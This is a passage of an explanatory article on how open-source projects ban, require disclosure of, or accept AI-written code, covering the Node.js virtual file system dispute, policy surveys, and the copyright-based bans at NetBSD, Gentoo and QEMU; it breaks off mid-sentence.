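# Banning, disclosing or accepting AI-written code in open-source projects

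## How a change enters an open-source project, and what AI altered

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, alter and redistribute its source code. Most open-source projects also take changes from outsiders, and the maintainers, who decide whether to accept those changes, are often volunteers. Since 2024 a growing number of projects have adopted rules on AI code, meaning code written partly or wholly by a language model, even if a human edited it afterwards. Some projects refuse it, some accept it if the contributor discloses the use of AI, and some accept it if a named person takes responsibility for it. Maintainers cannot reliably recognise AI code by reading it, so under any of these rules they depend to some degree on what contributors tell them.

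### The Node.js dispute

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, on millions of servers. On 22 January 2026, Matteo Collina, a member of its Technical Steering Committee, opened a pull request, a proposed change that a contributor asks maintainers to merge. Collina's *Virtual File System for Node.js* (2026) would let programs treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. The change was almost 19,000 lines long.

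Collina had built it over Christmas 2025 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and said so from the start. He writes in *The DCO Debate* (2026), published in Adventures in Nodeland, that the agent did the repetitive work of implementing every file-system method and writing the tests and documentation. He says he designed the architecture and the programming interface and checked every line.

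Fedor Indutny, a long-time core contributor, still objected. His petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, urged the steering committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that more than 80 developers backed it. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) summarised the complaint as two doubts raised by a change of this size, both of which could apply even to good code: whether the contributor had the right to submit it, and whether reviewers could adequately verify it.

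### From proposal to merge

Under Node.js's contributor guide, contributors start in private by creating a branch, which is a separate line of work. They edit the files, run an automatic style check, and save their edits as commits, each a recorded set of changes with a message explaining it. Then they open the pull request (Linux kernel contributors email the equivalent, as patches). Automated tests run, and from that point the change takes other people's time.

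A small case shows how much time review can take. On 4 March 2026, the Node.js maintainer Rafael Gonzaga opened a pull request proposing a page of guidelines on the use of AI (RafaelGSS, 2026, *doc: create ai-guidelines and include to CONTRIBUTING*). A bot requested reviews from the steering committee, and reviewers went through the draft sentence by sentence. The draft told contributors to complete the pull-request template fully. One reviewer asked whether Node.js had such a template, another found that its contents made the instruction impossible to follow, and the sentence was removed. After ten days, the pull request had its first approval and no open objections. Indutny then objected that model output cannot count as open source, because it carries no licence from the original authors and doesn't credit them.

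On 29 May Gonzaga dismissed that objection under a project guideline that lets objections lapse after two weeks without a response. The same day another maintainer, Joyee Cheung, suggested new wording for most of the page. The request was still open in July. Its commit listed nine co-authors besides Gonzaga.

When reviewers are satisfied, a maintainer merges the change into the main code. Somebody then has to fix and update that code for as long as the project keeps it, and the original contributor may not stay that long.

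Gonzaga's commit message ended with nine lines marked Co-authored-by and one marked Signed-off-by. By adding a Signed-off-by line, a named person makes the statement in the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that came out of the Linux kernel community and is now used by many projects. In the version in Node.js's contributing guide, the contributor certifies that the work was "created in whole or in part by me" and that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. An alternative clause covers work based on earlier code, provided that, to the best of the contributor's knowledge, that code's licence permits this use. Maintainers normally rely on the person's certification without investigating it.

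Indutny argued that nobody can honestly sign the DCO for model output, because a model may have learned from code under incompatible licences and models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data. He compared the agent to `cp -rf`, a command that copies files. It is also a tool, but copying someone else's code with it does not give you the right to submit that code. Collina answered that the signer is responsible, just as if they had copied the code by hand. He cited Red Hat's lawyers, who hold that the DCO never required every line to be the contributor's own creative expression, and the OpenJS Foundation, Node.js's legal home, whose counsel saw no conflict with the DCO. This reasonably answers whether a contributor may sign, but not how they would find out that a passage came from somewhere else.

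Meanwhile, maintainers merged an experimental version of the virtual file system through a separate pull request, and it shipped in Node.js 26.4.0 on 24 June (du Hamel, *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)*, 2026). Node.js's *Virtual File System* documentation still labels it experimental. Collina's original request remained open in July. Gonzaga's guidelines were also still open, so Node.js had shipped the feature before it had a written rule on AI code.

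### What coding agents changed

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surrounding program sends the task to the model, carries out the tool calls it returns (reading files, editing them, running tests), adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again until the task is complete. Some agents then commit the change or open the pull request themselves. Earlier completion tools finished a line or a block while a person typed, whereas an agent can turn a bug report into a complete pull request, sometimes within minutes.

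Reading that pull request still takes as long as it did before AI. Yang and colleagues quote a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library, as saying that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". The burden on reviewers grows with the size of the pull request. After the dispute began, Node.js adopted a policy on large pull requests, which it defines as those above 5,000 lines of net change, and warned that they tend to get poorer reviews because reviewers tire. Collina's was nearly four times that size. At 300 lines an hour, a pace chosen only for illustration, reading it once would take more than sixty hours.

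The Godot Foundation, which supports the game engine Godot, described the same problem in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026). Pull requests had become easier to make and more numerous, while the number of people able to review them had stayed the same. The foundation concedes that Godot was already short of reviewers before AI but had managed to ignore the shortage. It adds that reviewing is tedious, and that volunteers put up with it partly because their comments teach a newcomer who may one day become a maintainer. That reason disappears if the comments are only fed back into a model.

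Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, trace the strain to assumptions that open-source projects had rarely needed to state: a patch has a human author who understands it, someone can vouch for where it came from, and the contributor has put in enough effort to make it worth reviewing. The effort of writing a passable patch used to deter most people who did not care about the project.

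Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-quality AI output that people submit with little checking, and that looks plausible at first but proves worthless on inspection. The webpack project, which makes a bundling tool for JavaScript, calls it an "extractive contribution" in its AI policy, reasoning that anyone who sends unreviewed model output is extracting design and review work from the maintainers. The problem extends to bug reports. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026), an account of a Node.js summit held in London that April, describes a flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports, largely from people seeking bounties or public credit. Many duplicated other reports or gave no steps to reproduce the problem. Pausing bug bounties and tightening the requirements for reporters had not been enough to contain the flood.

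Collina had read all of the code in his pull request and could answer questions about it, so it was not slop in this sense. It would have been acceptable under a rule against careless work but not under a rule against AI. Much of the disagreement between projects is about which of these rules to adopt.

### How many projects use coding agents

Robbes and colleagues estimated adoption by searching GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, for traces that agents leave. Some traces are files of instructions for the agent, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Others are in commits and pull requests, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. In a follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), they repeated the search on the older sample and extended it to projects created after 29 August 2025.

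| Sample | Projects | Share with traces of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Older projects, 21 February 2026 | 128,018 | 22.20% to 28.66% |
| Older projects, early April 2026 | 127,670 | 26.46% to 32.89% |
| New projects, early April 2026 | 12,794 | 71.83% to 76.15% |

These figures are often shortened to "about 30% of projects and 76% of new ones". The lower number in each range is the share of projects in which the search found evidence of agent use. The upper number adds an estimate of the use it missed. Among new projects with agent files, only 73% also had commits that the search could attribute to an agent. The researchers assumed that the search missed agent commits at the same rate in projects without such files, and raised the estimate accordingly.

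A project counts as an adopter if it has a single trace of AI use, so adoption figures give little indication of how much code came from a model. Use varies widely among adopters. Among projects with both agent files and agent commits, 52% of the new ones and 26% of the older ones had traces in more than a fifth of their commits. The share across all commits is much smaller. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) puts AI-attributed commits at 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 and 6.7% by March 2026 in the projects it covers.

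The samples are also selective because they exclude forks and any project with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 100 commits or 5,000 lines of code. A great many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents. The direction of change is clearer. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) had earlier estimated adoption at 15 to 19% in October 2025.

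For a maintainer, the most important limit is that users can turn off commit traces in an agent's settings. Code pasted from a chatbot may not leave any either. The researchers could count only AI use that left traces, and a maintainer who looks for the same traces will also miss contributors who left none.

### Three kinds of rule

A project with a ban refuses AI-written code, with or without exceptions. The operating system Redox OS has one of the shortest bans in the catalogue Open Source Says No: "Redox OS does not accept contributions generated by LLMs" (large language models). The programming language Zig also has a ban.

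Under a disclosure rule, maintainers accept AI-written code if the contributor says that AI was used, and how. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for errors, welcomes AI-assisted work, but its *AI Usage Policy* states that if you generate a pull request with AI, "you must clearly disclose this in your submission". ESLint's maintainers may close undisclosed AI work without review and block repeat offenders. RPCS3, a PlayStation 3 emulator, also accepts AI-written code if contributors disclose it.

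An accountability rule allows AI code if a named human has reviewed it and takes full responsibility for it. OpenInfra, a foundation for open-source infrastructure software, says that "humans stay accountable for everything they submit, exactly as they always have". The Linux kernel follows this principle. According to Collina's summary of its rules, only a human may add the Signed-off-by line, and that person must have reviewed all the AI-generated code.

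The types overlap. According to the same summary, kernel contributors also had to disclose AI help in an Assisted-by line, and the operating system NetBSD bans AI code, but its core team can grant exceptions. Yang and colleagues instead put disclosure and accountability in one class, and use a separate class for projects that simply hold AI code to their existing quality standards.

To enforce a ban or a disclosure rule, maintainers must find out how the code was produced, but they can enforce an accountability rule by questioning the contributor. Collina suggests asking whether the contributor can explain the design choices, respond to feedback without going back to the AI, and maintain the code in a year. Maintainers can ask anyone these questions, although in a written exchange the contributor may be using a model to answer.

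### Events from 2024 to December 2026

Most of the rules are recent. Of the 92 dedicated AI policy files whose history Hora and colleagues traced, 8 date from 2025 and 84 from 2026.

- **April and May 2024.** The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, forbade contributions made with AI tools. NetBSD followed with its rule that AI code needs the core team's written approval.
- **January to March 2026.** Collina opened his pull request, Gonzaga proposed guidelines, and Indutny launched his petition.
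- **30 June 2026.** The Godot Foundation announced tighter contribution policies.
- **July 2026.** Members of Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, voted to stop hosting software that is mostly AI-generated, as reported by Sneddon (2026), in *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*. The compiler project GCC published a policy the same month.
- **By 1 September 2026.** Debian, another Linux distribution, had rejected a ban and kept disclosure voluntary, with responsibility resting on the contributor, according to Smith (2026), in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*.
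- **October 2026.** Kernel developers discussed ending the Assisted-by requirement. A report from the news site LWN, which LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes, has them agreeing that the information need not stay in the permanent record and could go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, presented the change as made; Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) called it a proposal.
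- **27 October 2026.** Strudel, a project for making music with live code, published a ban on AI output that leaves contributors free to use models privately for research or finding bugs. McLean (2026), in *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development*, gives the text.
- **November 2026.** Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, looked back on a year in which the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty and GitHub began letting maintainers restrict who may open a pull request at all.

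## How many projects ban, restrict or accept AI code

Most popular open-source projects have no written rule on AI code. Among those that do, most accept AI code on conditions, and about a seventh to a fifth refuse it. The share that refuse depends on the projects sampled and the definition of refusal, so a maintainer who wants to know what comparable projects do needs to check both.

### Popular repositories on GitHub

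Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, started from the 2,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, leaving out forks, repositories with fewer than 100 commits and any without a commit in 2026. They looked for rules in contribution guides, in dedicated files such as AI_POLICY.md and in the instruction files that coding agents read. Searching for keywords was not enough, because many popular projects are themselves about AI. Of the 317 contribution guides that mentioned AI, only 228 contained rules for contributors. In all, 245 repositories had a policy. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel, the Apache Software Foundation and Zig, for a total of 281.

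The three researchers each read a third of the policies. To check their consistency, two of them classified the same 30 policies on six points and agreed on 162 of the 180 judgements.

Of the 281 policies, 234 (83.3%) permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 42 (14.9%) forbid it, and five give no guidance on code. Permission usually has conditions. A high level of human involvement is required in 189 policies (67.3%), meaning that the contributor has to understand, review, test or explain the change. Contributors must disclose AI use under 137 policies (48.8%), though projects differ on where the disclosure goes and what it must contain. In 122 policies (43.4%), contributors are expressly responsible for what they submit, and no policy releases them from that responsibility.

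These percentages are calculated from a total that includes projects that ban AI code. Those projects have little reason to ask for disclosure, so the share that requires it is probably higher among projects that accept AI code, and could be as high as 59% (137 of 234). Many policies combine several conditions. The most common combination, found in 35 policies, covers code, human involvement, disclosure and accountability, while 29 policies cover only code.

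These percentages are shares of policies, and most projects have no policy. The search found none in 1,755 of the 2,000 popular repositories, or almost 88%. All 42 bans together would equal 2.1% of the 2,000, and the true share is lower because some of the bans, such as Zig's, come from the 36 added projects. Reading the 14.9% as "15% of popular projects ban AI code" therefore overstates the share at least sevenfold. Only 10 to 12% of the popular repositories expressly permit or encourage AI code.

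The search will have missed some rules, such as those published only on a project's website. But written rules are probably even rarer among less popular projects. Hora and colleagues found dedicated AI policy files in 33 of the top 2,000 repositories, and a search of the top 10,000 found 92. If the two counts are comparable, the rate falls from 1.7% in the top 2,000 to 0.7% in the next 8,000. The median repository with a policy has 27,200 stars and 328 contributors, so the maintainer of a small library will find few similar projects in this sample.

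### Whether projects are becoming more permissive

In an earlier survey, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (May 2026), Hora and Robbes searched the 1,000 most-starred repositories and found 118 policies. They classed 60 as welcoming AI, 32 as permitting it and 26 as discouraging it, which makes 78% permissive. Hora and colleagues compare that figure with the 83.3% in their later survey and see no sign of a move towards restriction.

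This is weak evidence of a trend, because the categories changed between the surveys. "Discouraging" was broader than "forbidding" and included the social network Mastodon, whose maintainers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, and NewPipe, an Android video app that generally prohibits AI for new features and larger changes. In May, 51% of policies "welcomed" AI, but in September only 7.1% "encouraged" it. Projects are unlikely to have become less favorable to AI that quickly. Hora and Robbes had counted TypeScript as welcoming, although its policy only calls AI tools "acceptable". The sample also changed, with another thousand repositories and the 36 additions.

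### Hand-picked lists

On 2 December 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed AI code as banned in 30 projects. It uses the label loosely, including for pdfcpu, a PDF tool whose policy bans only work "created substantially by AI tools".

The catalogue had listed only 22 bans on 11 November, but the eight added over the next three weeks aren't necessarily new. One is from the video downloader yt-dlp, whose ban Hora and colleagues had already quoted in their survey. Somebody submitted another, from OpenJDK (the open-source version of Java), by hand.

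Meilisearch, a search engine, seems to have changed its rule. Hora and colleagues quote its contribution guide in August as requiring disclosure of AI use. By 11 November, Open Source Says No was quoting the same guide as refusing any AI-generated content from outside contributors. Any list of policies can go out of date within a few months, so a maintainer who wants to copy a rule should read the current text.

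Kate Holterhoff of the analyst firm RedMonk has kept a running survey since February 2026. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* began with 32 organisations and had grown to 86 by June, largely through tips from readers. People who follow the subject are probably more likely to report a ban than a disclosure rule, so the tips may tilt the survey towards bans. On 3 April Holterhoff added nine organisations suggested by two readers, and RedMonk names six of them as examples of bans: GIMP, gedit, LÖVE, OpenTTD, Forgejo and Asahi Linux. Another of the nine, Node.js, had no policy and was included because of its petition. Even so, RedMonk found that most of the organisations with a formal policy, 72 at the time, permit AI-assisted contributions, under widely varying conditions.

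Hand-picked lists still help find projects that a ranking of GitHub repositories misses. The *Slopfree Software Index*, a list of projects that refuse AI, includes Gentoo, NetBSD and the phone operating system postmarketOS, all hosted mainly outside GitHub. It also includes Creative Commons, which has one rule for all its current open-source projects, so counting policies gives one ban where counting projects would give many.

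| Source | Date | Where the projects came from | Policies or projects | Refuse AI code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | February 2026 | Popular repositories, then links from their policies | 67 | 14 (20.9%) |
| Hora and Robbes | May 2026 | 1,000 most-starred repositories | 118 | 26 (22%), including "discouraged" |
| Hora and colleagues | September 2026 | 2,000 most-starred repositories, plus 36 additions | 281 | 42 (14.9%) |

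The differences between the rows are too small, and the methods too different, to support a ranking or a trend over the year. In all the counts, acceptance with conditions is the usual rule. Hora and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 385 policies, by Yunqi Chen and colleagues, which also found that projects mostly regulate AI-assisted work and seldom prohibit it.

### Three orientations

Yang and colleagues asked what each project takes the problem to be. They screened the 800 most-starred repositories and found 37 projects with explicit rules, then followed links from those rules to 30 more. The 67 cases consist of 58 repositories and nine foundations or other communities. The researchers say that they did not aim to estimate how common each type of policy is, so their percentages describe the 67 cases and nothing wider. They gave each case one main orientation:

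- **Prohibitionist (14 cases).** The project asks whether AI code should enter review at all, and answers no, typically because nobody can settle where the code came from or what licence applies. The emulator QEMU declines contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content".
- **Boundary-and-accountability (40 cases).** AI code may enter under rules written specially for it. CloudNativePG, which runs PostgreSQL databases on Kubernetes, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer" in review. The language-model software llama.cpp allows AI only in an assisting role and requires disclosure.
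- **Quality-first (13 cases).** The project applies its existing standards and adds few rules about AI. At curl, contributors have the same duties on licensing and quality whether or not they used a model.

The prohibitionist cases correspond to bans. The boundary-and-accountability group includes both disclosure rules and accountability rules, which maintainers have to enforce differently. Quality-first projects are the closest to plain acceptance, but Yang and colleagues caution against reading this orientation as support for AI. Maintainers can reject a sprawling, unwanted pull request on the same grounds whether a person or an AI wrote it.

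The groups overlap. Twenty-three of the 67 cases mixed two orientations, and 43% of the boundary-and-accountability projects also banned some kinds of AI input outright, such as fully generated pull requests or unverified security reports. The two coders disagreed most often about whether a project was boundary-and-accountability or quality-first. Oh My Zsh, a popular add-on for the Zsh command line, shows why. Its maintainers say they are "not interested in policing tooling", and Yang and colleagues cite it as an example of the quality-first approach. But its contribution guide, as quoted by Hora and Robbes, asks people to mention any meaningful use of AI, which looks like a mild disclosure rule.

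Projects with different rules often share the same worries. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) found several recurring reasons behind policies: saving maintainers' attention, keeping someone accountable, keeping review a worthwhile exchange, dealing with legal and quality risks, and leaving newcomers a way to learn. From one close reading of the policies, RedMonk judges that most put code quality and the burden on reviewers ahead of copyright, but it acknowledges that other researchers might rate them differently.

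### Stricter rules for comments and bug reports

A project that accepts AI code may still refuse AI-written comments about that code. Hora and colleagues classified the rules for each activity separately, using "communication" to mean comments, discussions, code reviews and feedback.

| Activity | Forbid AI | Permit | Encourage | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 42 (14.9%) | 214 (76.2%) | 20 (7.1%) | 5 (1.8%) |
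| Communication | 78 (27.8%) | 39 (13.9%) | 2 (0.7%) | 162 (57.7%) |
| Issues, bugs and security reports | 41 (14.6%) | 44 (15.7%) | 3 (1.1%) | 193 (68.7%) |

More than half of the policies don't address communication. Of the 119 that do, about two-thirds forbid using AI for it, whereas 15% of those that address code forbid AI-written code. Only 42 policies forbid AI code, so at least 36 of the 78 that forbid AI-written communication are from projects that don't ban AI code. For example, the maintainers of Vector, a tool for collecting and routing data, encourage contributors to use AI tools but tell them to "Keep conversations human".

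Projects are more evenly split on AI-written bug reports. Maintainers need specific facts from a report, and a model can write a convincing report without those facts. NewPipe bans AI-written text in its issue and pull-request templates because, its maintainers say, it is long and "miss[es] critical information". Bitcoin only asks that anyone opening an issue be able to describe the problem in their own words.

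Outright bans often cover more than code. Of the 17 most-starred projects with bans that Open Source Says No listed on 2 December, 13 extend the ban to documentation and 10 to issues. RedMonk, however, observed that even projects with strict rules on code often make exceptions for documentation and translations. The two sources may differ because RedMonk's list has more foundations and fewer small repositories.

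Projects have a practical reason to be stricter about conversation than about code, because maintainers learn little from questioning a contributor if a model writes the answers. Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through software systems, states in its policy, "Code review is a discussion between people, not bots". But AI-written comments are no easier to identify with certainty than AI code. The database project DuckDB lets its maintainers hide comments they believe to be AI-written, so people with a stiff or formulaic style are at some risk of having their own comments hidden. A complete ban on AI-written comments also takes away a translation aid from contributors who are not comfortable in English. Directus, a content-management system, avoids that problem by letting people use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

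## Banning AI code on copyright grounds: NetBSD, Gentoo and QEMU

NetBSD, Gentoo and QEMU banned AI code over copyright concerns before most other projects had any rule on it. Gentoo and NetBSD acted in the spring of 2024. QEMU, which emulates one kind of computer on another, followed in June 2025. After more than a year of argument on a public mailing list, QEMU's developers replaced their ban in December 2026 with a rule that allows small AI-written changes.

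### Why a contributor might be unable to sign

The copyright argument has four steps:

1. Language models learn from large amounts of published code under many different licences, and they sometimes reproduce passages of it.
2. A reproduced passage keeps its original copyright. If its licence conflicts with the project's, the project has no right to distribute it. Even permissive licences usually require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's copyright notice, which a model is likely to leave out.
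3. The model does not indicate where its output came from, so the contributor cannot tell whether a passage is a copy.
4. In signing the DCO, the contributor certifies a right to submit the code. Someone who does not know whether the code is a copy cannot honestly certify that.

The strength of the first step depends on how often models reproduce passages long and distinctive enough for copyright to protect. QEMU's developers wrote a ban and then a proposal to relax it without estimating how often this happens. But QEMU's *Code provenance*, the document that contained the ban, already let reviewers suggest short snippets without signing for them, because trivial contributions may not be subject to copyright.

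The fourth step depends on how much a contributor has to know. Clause (a) of the DCO covers the contributor's own work, clause (b) covers work based on earlier code that is suitably licensed "to the best of my knowledge", and clause (c) covers work received from someone who made the same certification. QEMU's developers wrote that a contributor has to "fully understand" the code's copyright and licence status, and that they could not see how anyone could comply with (b) or (c) for model output. But full understanding is a stricter standard than the "best of my knowledge" in clause (b). The developers also left out clause (a), which a contributor who had designed a change and edited the model's code would probably choose.

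### Whether anyone owns AI output

The argument so far concerns code that belongs to somebody else. AI output may also belong to nobody, which raises different problems.

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but it did not have to decide how much human involvement is enough, because the applicant had named a machine as the sole author. For works that combine human and AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office advises in guidance quoted by LPAR that people may claim protection "for their own contributions to that work" and should identify those contributions when they register it. In *docs/devel*, a patch proposing to relax QEMU's ban, Paolo Bonzini (2026) described the status of model output as "converging towards non-copyrightability".

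Contributors can still have the right to submit AI code in which they hold no copyright, because nobody needs permission to use code that has no owner. The difficulty is in enforcing the project's own licence. A copyleft licence such as the GPL, which Linux uses, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source code on the same terms. The GPL can impose that condition only because copying the code would otherwise infringe copyright, so someone who takes only the parts without copyright can ignore it.

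LPAR's blog post takes this much further in response to the Linux kernel developers' plan to stop recording AI use in the permanent history. The post argues that if nobody can tell which parts a model wrote, nobody can claim US copyright in the whole, and companies will be free to turn Linux into a closed product. That conclusion is too strong, because the guidance tells applicants what to declare when they register a work and does not remove protection from human-written code that sits next to AI code. Most of the kernel's history also predates coding models. More realistically, a developer who sues over a recent file may have to prove which lines a person wrote, which would be harder without the records.

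Projects with permissive licences have less to lose here, since they place few conditions on reuse. But they face the same risk as any other project of including code copied from someone else.

### NetBSD's presumption

NetBSD's commit guidelines already had a rule against "tainted code" when its developers added a paragraph on AI in May 2024. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), a message to a NetBSD mailing list, contains both the old and new text. Under the older text, developers who commit code they did not write must check that its licence permits NetBSD to import and distribute it. They must also contact the code's authors, make sure there were no others, and verify "that they did not copy any other code".

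That procedure depends on having someone to ask, and a model's account of where a passage came from is unreliable. Under the new paragraph, code from a language model is therefore "presumed to be tainted", and developers may commit it only if the core team, which leads the project, has first agreed in writing. This means NetBSD's developers can refuse a patch without showing that it contains copied code.

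Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) attributes the ban to the fear that code under an incompatible or proprietary licence could end up in NetBSD. This concern doesn't depend on code quality, so it applies equally to carefully reviewed patches and careless ones.

The paragraph gives no criteria for granting the exception and does not require the core team to publish its decisions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the team has ever approved any AI code. A developer who asked for approval would also have trouble offering evidence against the presumption, which exists because nobody can trace where the output came from. The core team would probably have to decide by the kind of change, for example by approving a mechanical edit in which there is little to copy.

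### Gentoo's three reasons

The Gentoo council's ban is broader. Michał Górny, who proposed it, reported that the council approved it unanimously on 14 April 2024. It forbids "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. In his proposal on the Gentoo mailing list, Górny wrote that the ban would cover code, ebuilds (the scripts Gentoo's package manager uses to build programs), documentation, messages and bug reports.

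Górny gave three reasons for a ban. On copyright, Górny saw "a good risk" that the tools would produce material that Gentoo could not legally use. On quality, Górny accepted that a careful person might get good help from a model, but thought Gentoo could not count on every contributor to know the dangers. The ethical complaints were that AI companies disregard copyright and people, and waste energy.

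Gentoo's council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that "does not pose copyright, ethical and quality concerns". The tool appears to need to meet all three conditions, so a model trained only on suitably licensed code would remove the copyright objection but could still fail on energy use or quality. The same model would remove the whole stated basis of NetBSD's presumption. Its training data would have to be chosen very selectively, though, because, as QEMU's developers pointed out, even entirely open-source training data comes under a variety of licences, some of them incompatible with a given project's.

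Robin Johnson, a Gentoo developer, disagreed about quality. Johnson wrote that models could probably already write ebuilds with fewer violations of Gentoo's quality checks than most contributors, and that the larger problem was people who submitted poor output without realising it was poor. Johnson also wanted Gentoo to amend its existing copyright policy to say that signing the DCO, or Gentoo's own version of it, was not acceptable for AI-generated works "at this time", and to add guidelines for works that nobody can copyright.

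Gentoo's ban covers only its original content. "We can't do much about upstream projects using it", Górny wrote, meaning the projects whose software Gentoo packages. People who install Gentoo still receive AI code, including whatever the Linux kernel has accepted. The ban can keep copied passages out of Gentoo's ebuilds and documentation, but these are a small part of what users install.

### QEMU's ban and an exception nobody could use

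QEMU's developers based their ban entirely on the DCO. Daniel Berrangé, who drafted the ban, concluded in the cover letter to the *docs* patch series that QEMU must "(for now) explicitly decline to (knowingly) accept AI generated code". He expected to reconsider in a few years, when the law might be clearer. Contributors could still use AI for research, static analysis and debugging if they kept its output out of their patches.

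Berrangé left the draft unmerged for a time. Markus Armbruster, who revived it, reported in an earlier cover letter that Berrangé feared it "might go too far in its interpretation of the DCO requirements". Armbruster thought the text was basically fine, and that it made sense to start with a simple, strict rule because "relaxing policy is easier than tightening it". Pavel Hrdina, in *docs*, then proposed the text for libvirt, a related project for managing virtual machines, changing little more than the project's name.

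At first QEMU allowed exceptions if a contributor could show the licence and copyright status of a tool's output in relation to its training data. In September 2025 Bonzini objected in *docs/code-provenance* that nobody knew how to do this, which made the exception process "impossible to use". Bonzini wanted to allow simple tasks that leave the model little to invent, such as updating every call to a function or adding type annotations to Python code. A proposed exception in the same document therefore covered changes with "limited creative content".

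The developers then replaced the impossible test with a looser one. Contributors seeking an exception had to explain what they wanted to use AI for, and agree with the project on why they could credibly sign the DCO in that case. Bonzini wrote in the commit message that such exceptions record a position that a reasonable contributor could hold and that the project is comfortable with, but do not "solve the AI copyright problem". This was an important concession, because the project would now accept a judgement about how likely copying was instead of requiring certainty about where the code came from. But QEMU's document still listed no approved exceptions in August 2026.

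### Replies to the copyright argument

Defenders of AI code often reply, as Collina did in the Node.js dispute, that the signer already carries this risk for code copied by hand. This settles who is to blame, but it doesn't answer the argument. Someone who pastes code knows it is copied and can look up the licence, but model output may be copied with no sign of it. A signature also doesn't give the project a licence, so the maintainers would still have to remove any passage that turned out to be copied.

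OpenInfra shifts responsibility in the same way. It generally permits AI contributions if contributors and reviewers follow its checklists and the code is compatible with the project's licence. Unlike NetBSD, which also requires compatible code, OpenInfra trusts contributors to judge whether AI code meets that requirement.

Collina pointed out that Red Hat, which employs many open-source developers, does not read the DCO as requiring creative authorship of every line, and Bonzini accepts this reading. Under it, AI code does not fail the DCO merely because a machine wrote it, but copied passages remain a problem. Red Hat concedes, in a sentence that Bonzini quotes, that "the possibility of occasional replication cannot be ignored".

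Red Hat judged that risk acceptable. Bonzini notes that individual developers lack a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them from QEMU for a long time. A volunteer project can therefore agree with Red Hat about the DCO and still reasonably refuse the risk. Red Hat's staff have come to different conclusions. Berrangé drafted QEMU's ban, Hrdina proposed copying it, and Bonzini proposed relaxing it; all three post from Red Hat addresses. The company's public advice is clearer. *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks 2026) puts human accountability ahead of bans on specific tools.

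The strongest objection to a ban is that maintainers who cannot recognise AI code carry the copyright risk anyway. QEMU's ban applied only where maintainers knew or suspected that a contributor had used AI. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, reports that AI slop in QEMU's bug tracker had become harder to identify over the year, and there is little reason to expect AI-written patches to be easier to spot. A ban therefore cannot keep a codebase free of copied passages, though it can reduce their number because honest contributors will comply. Nobody can measure the size of that reduction. A ban may also help a project show good faith. Under US law, unknowing copying is still infringement, but knowledge can increase the damages.

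But a ban also gives contributors who use AI anyway a reason to hide it. If a copyright holder later complains about one passage, the maintainers will have no record of which other code was written with AI. A disclosure rule would give them at least a partial record.

### How QEMU relaxed its rule

Michael Tsirkin (2026), in *code-provenance*, proposed a set of exceptions on 25 May 2026 as "a first step towards moving with the times". One exception would have allowed AI code whose creative part was clearly specific to QEMU and therefore came from the prompt. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, thought this exception was much too broad and asked for a discussion before anyone changed the text.

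Bonzini posted a fuller proposal three days later and revised it the next day. It kept the original concern about copied code, but the risk no longer seemed high to Bonzini because projects that accepted AI code had "not run into serious legal trouble so far". No other reply addresses how likely the harm is. This evidence is weak, though, because few projects had accepted much AI code for long, and copyright holders cannot complain about copies they have not noticed.

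The stronger part of the proposal does not depend on that estimate. Bonzini doubted that contributors could prevent copying by being attentive, so the proposal limited AI to places where a copied passage would be easy to remove and unlikely to spread:

- **Mechanical changes.** Contributors should still prefer a conventional tool that gives the same result every time, and can ask the AI for help if they don't know how to use one.
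- **Small bug fixes.** The limit was 20 lines, not counting tests, and the contributor had to understand and explain the change.
- **Documentation and comments.** The contributor had to check every technical detail.
- **Tests.** The contributor had to confirm that a regression test fails without the fix and passes for the right reason.

Core code, on which other parts depend, stayed off limits unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. Maydell objected to that exception. He argued that an individual maintainer could reasonably take on extra work if the limits were meant to spare reviewers, but that the limits should apply to the whole project if they were meant to reduce how much code QEMU might one day have to remove. Tsirkin suggested that a maintainer could judge some code to be so specific to QEMU that there was no chance of accidental copying. Bonzini was thinking of cases where a human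 had already settled the design, such as updating a patch when the kernel interface it relied on changed during review.

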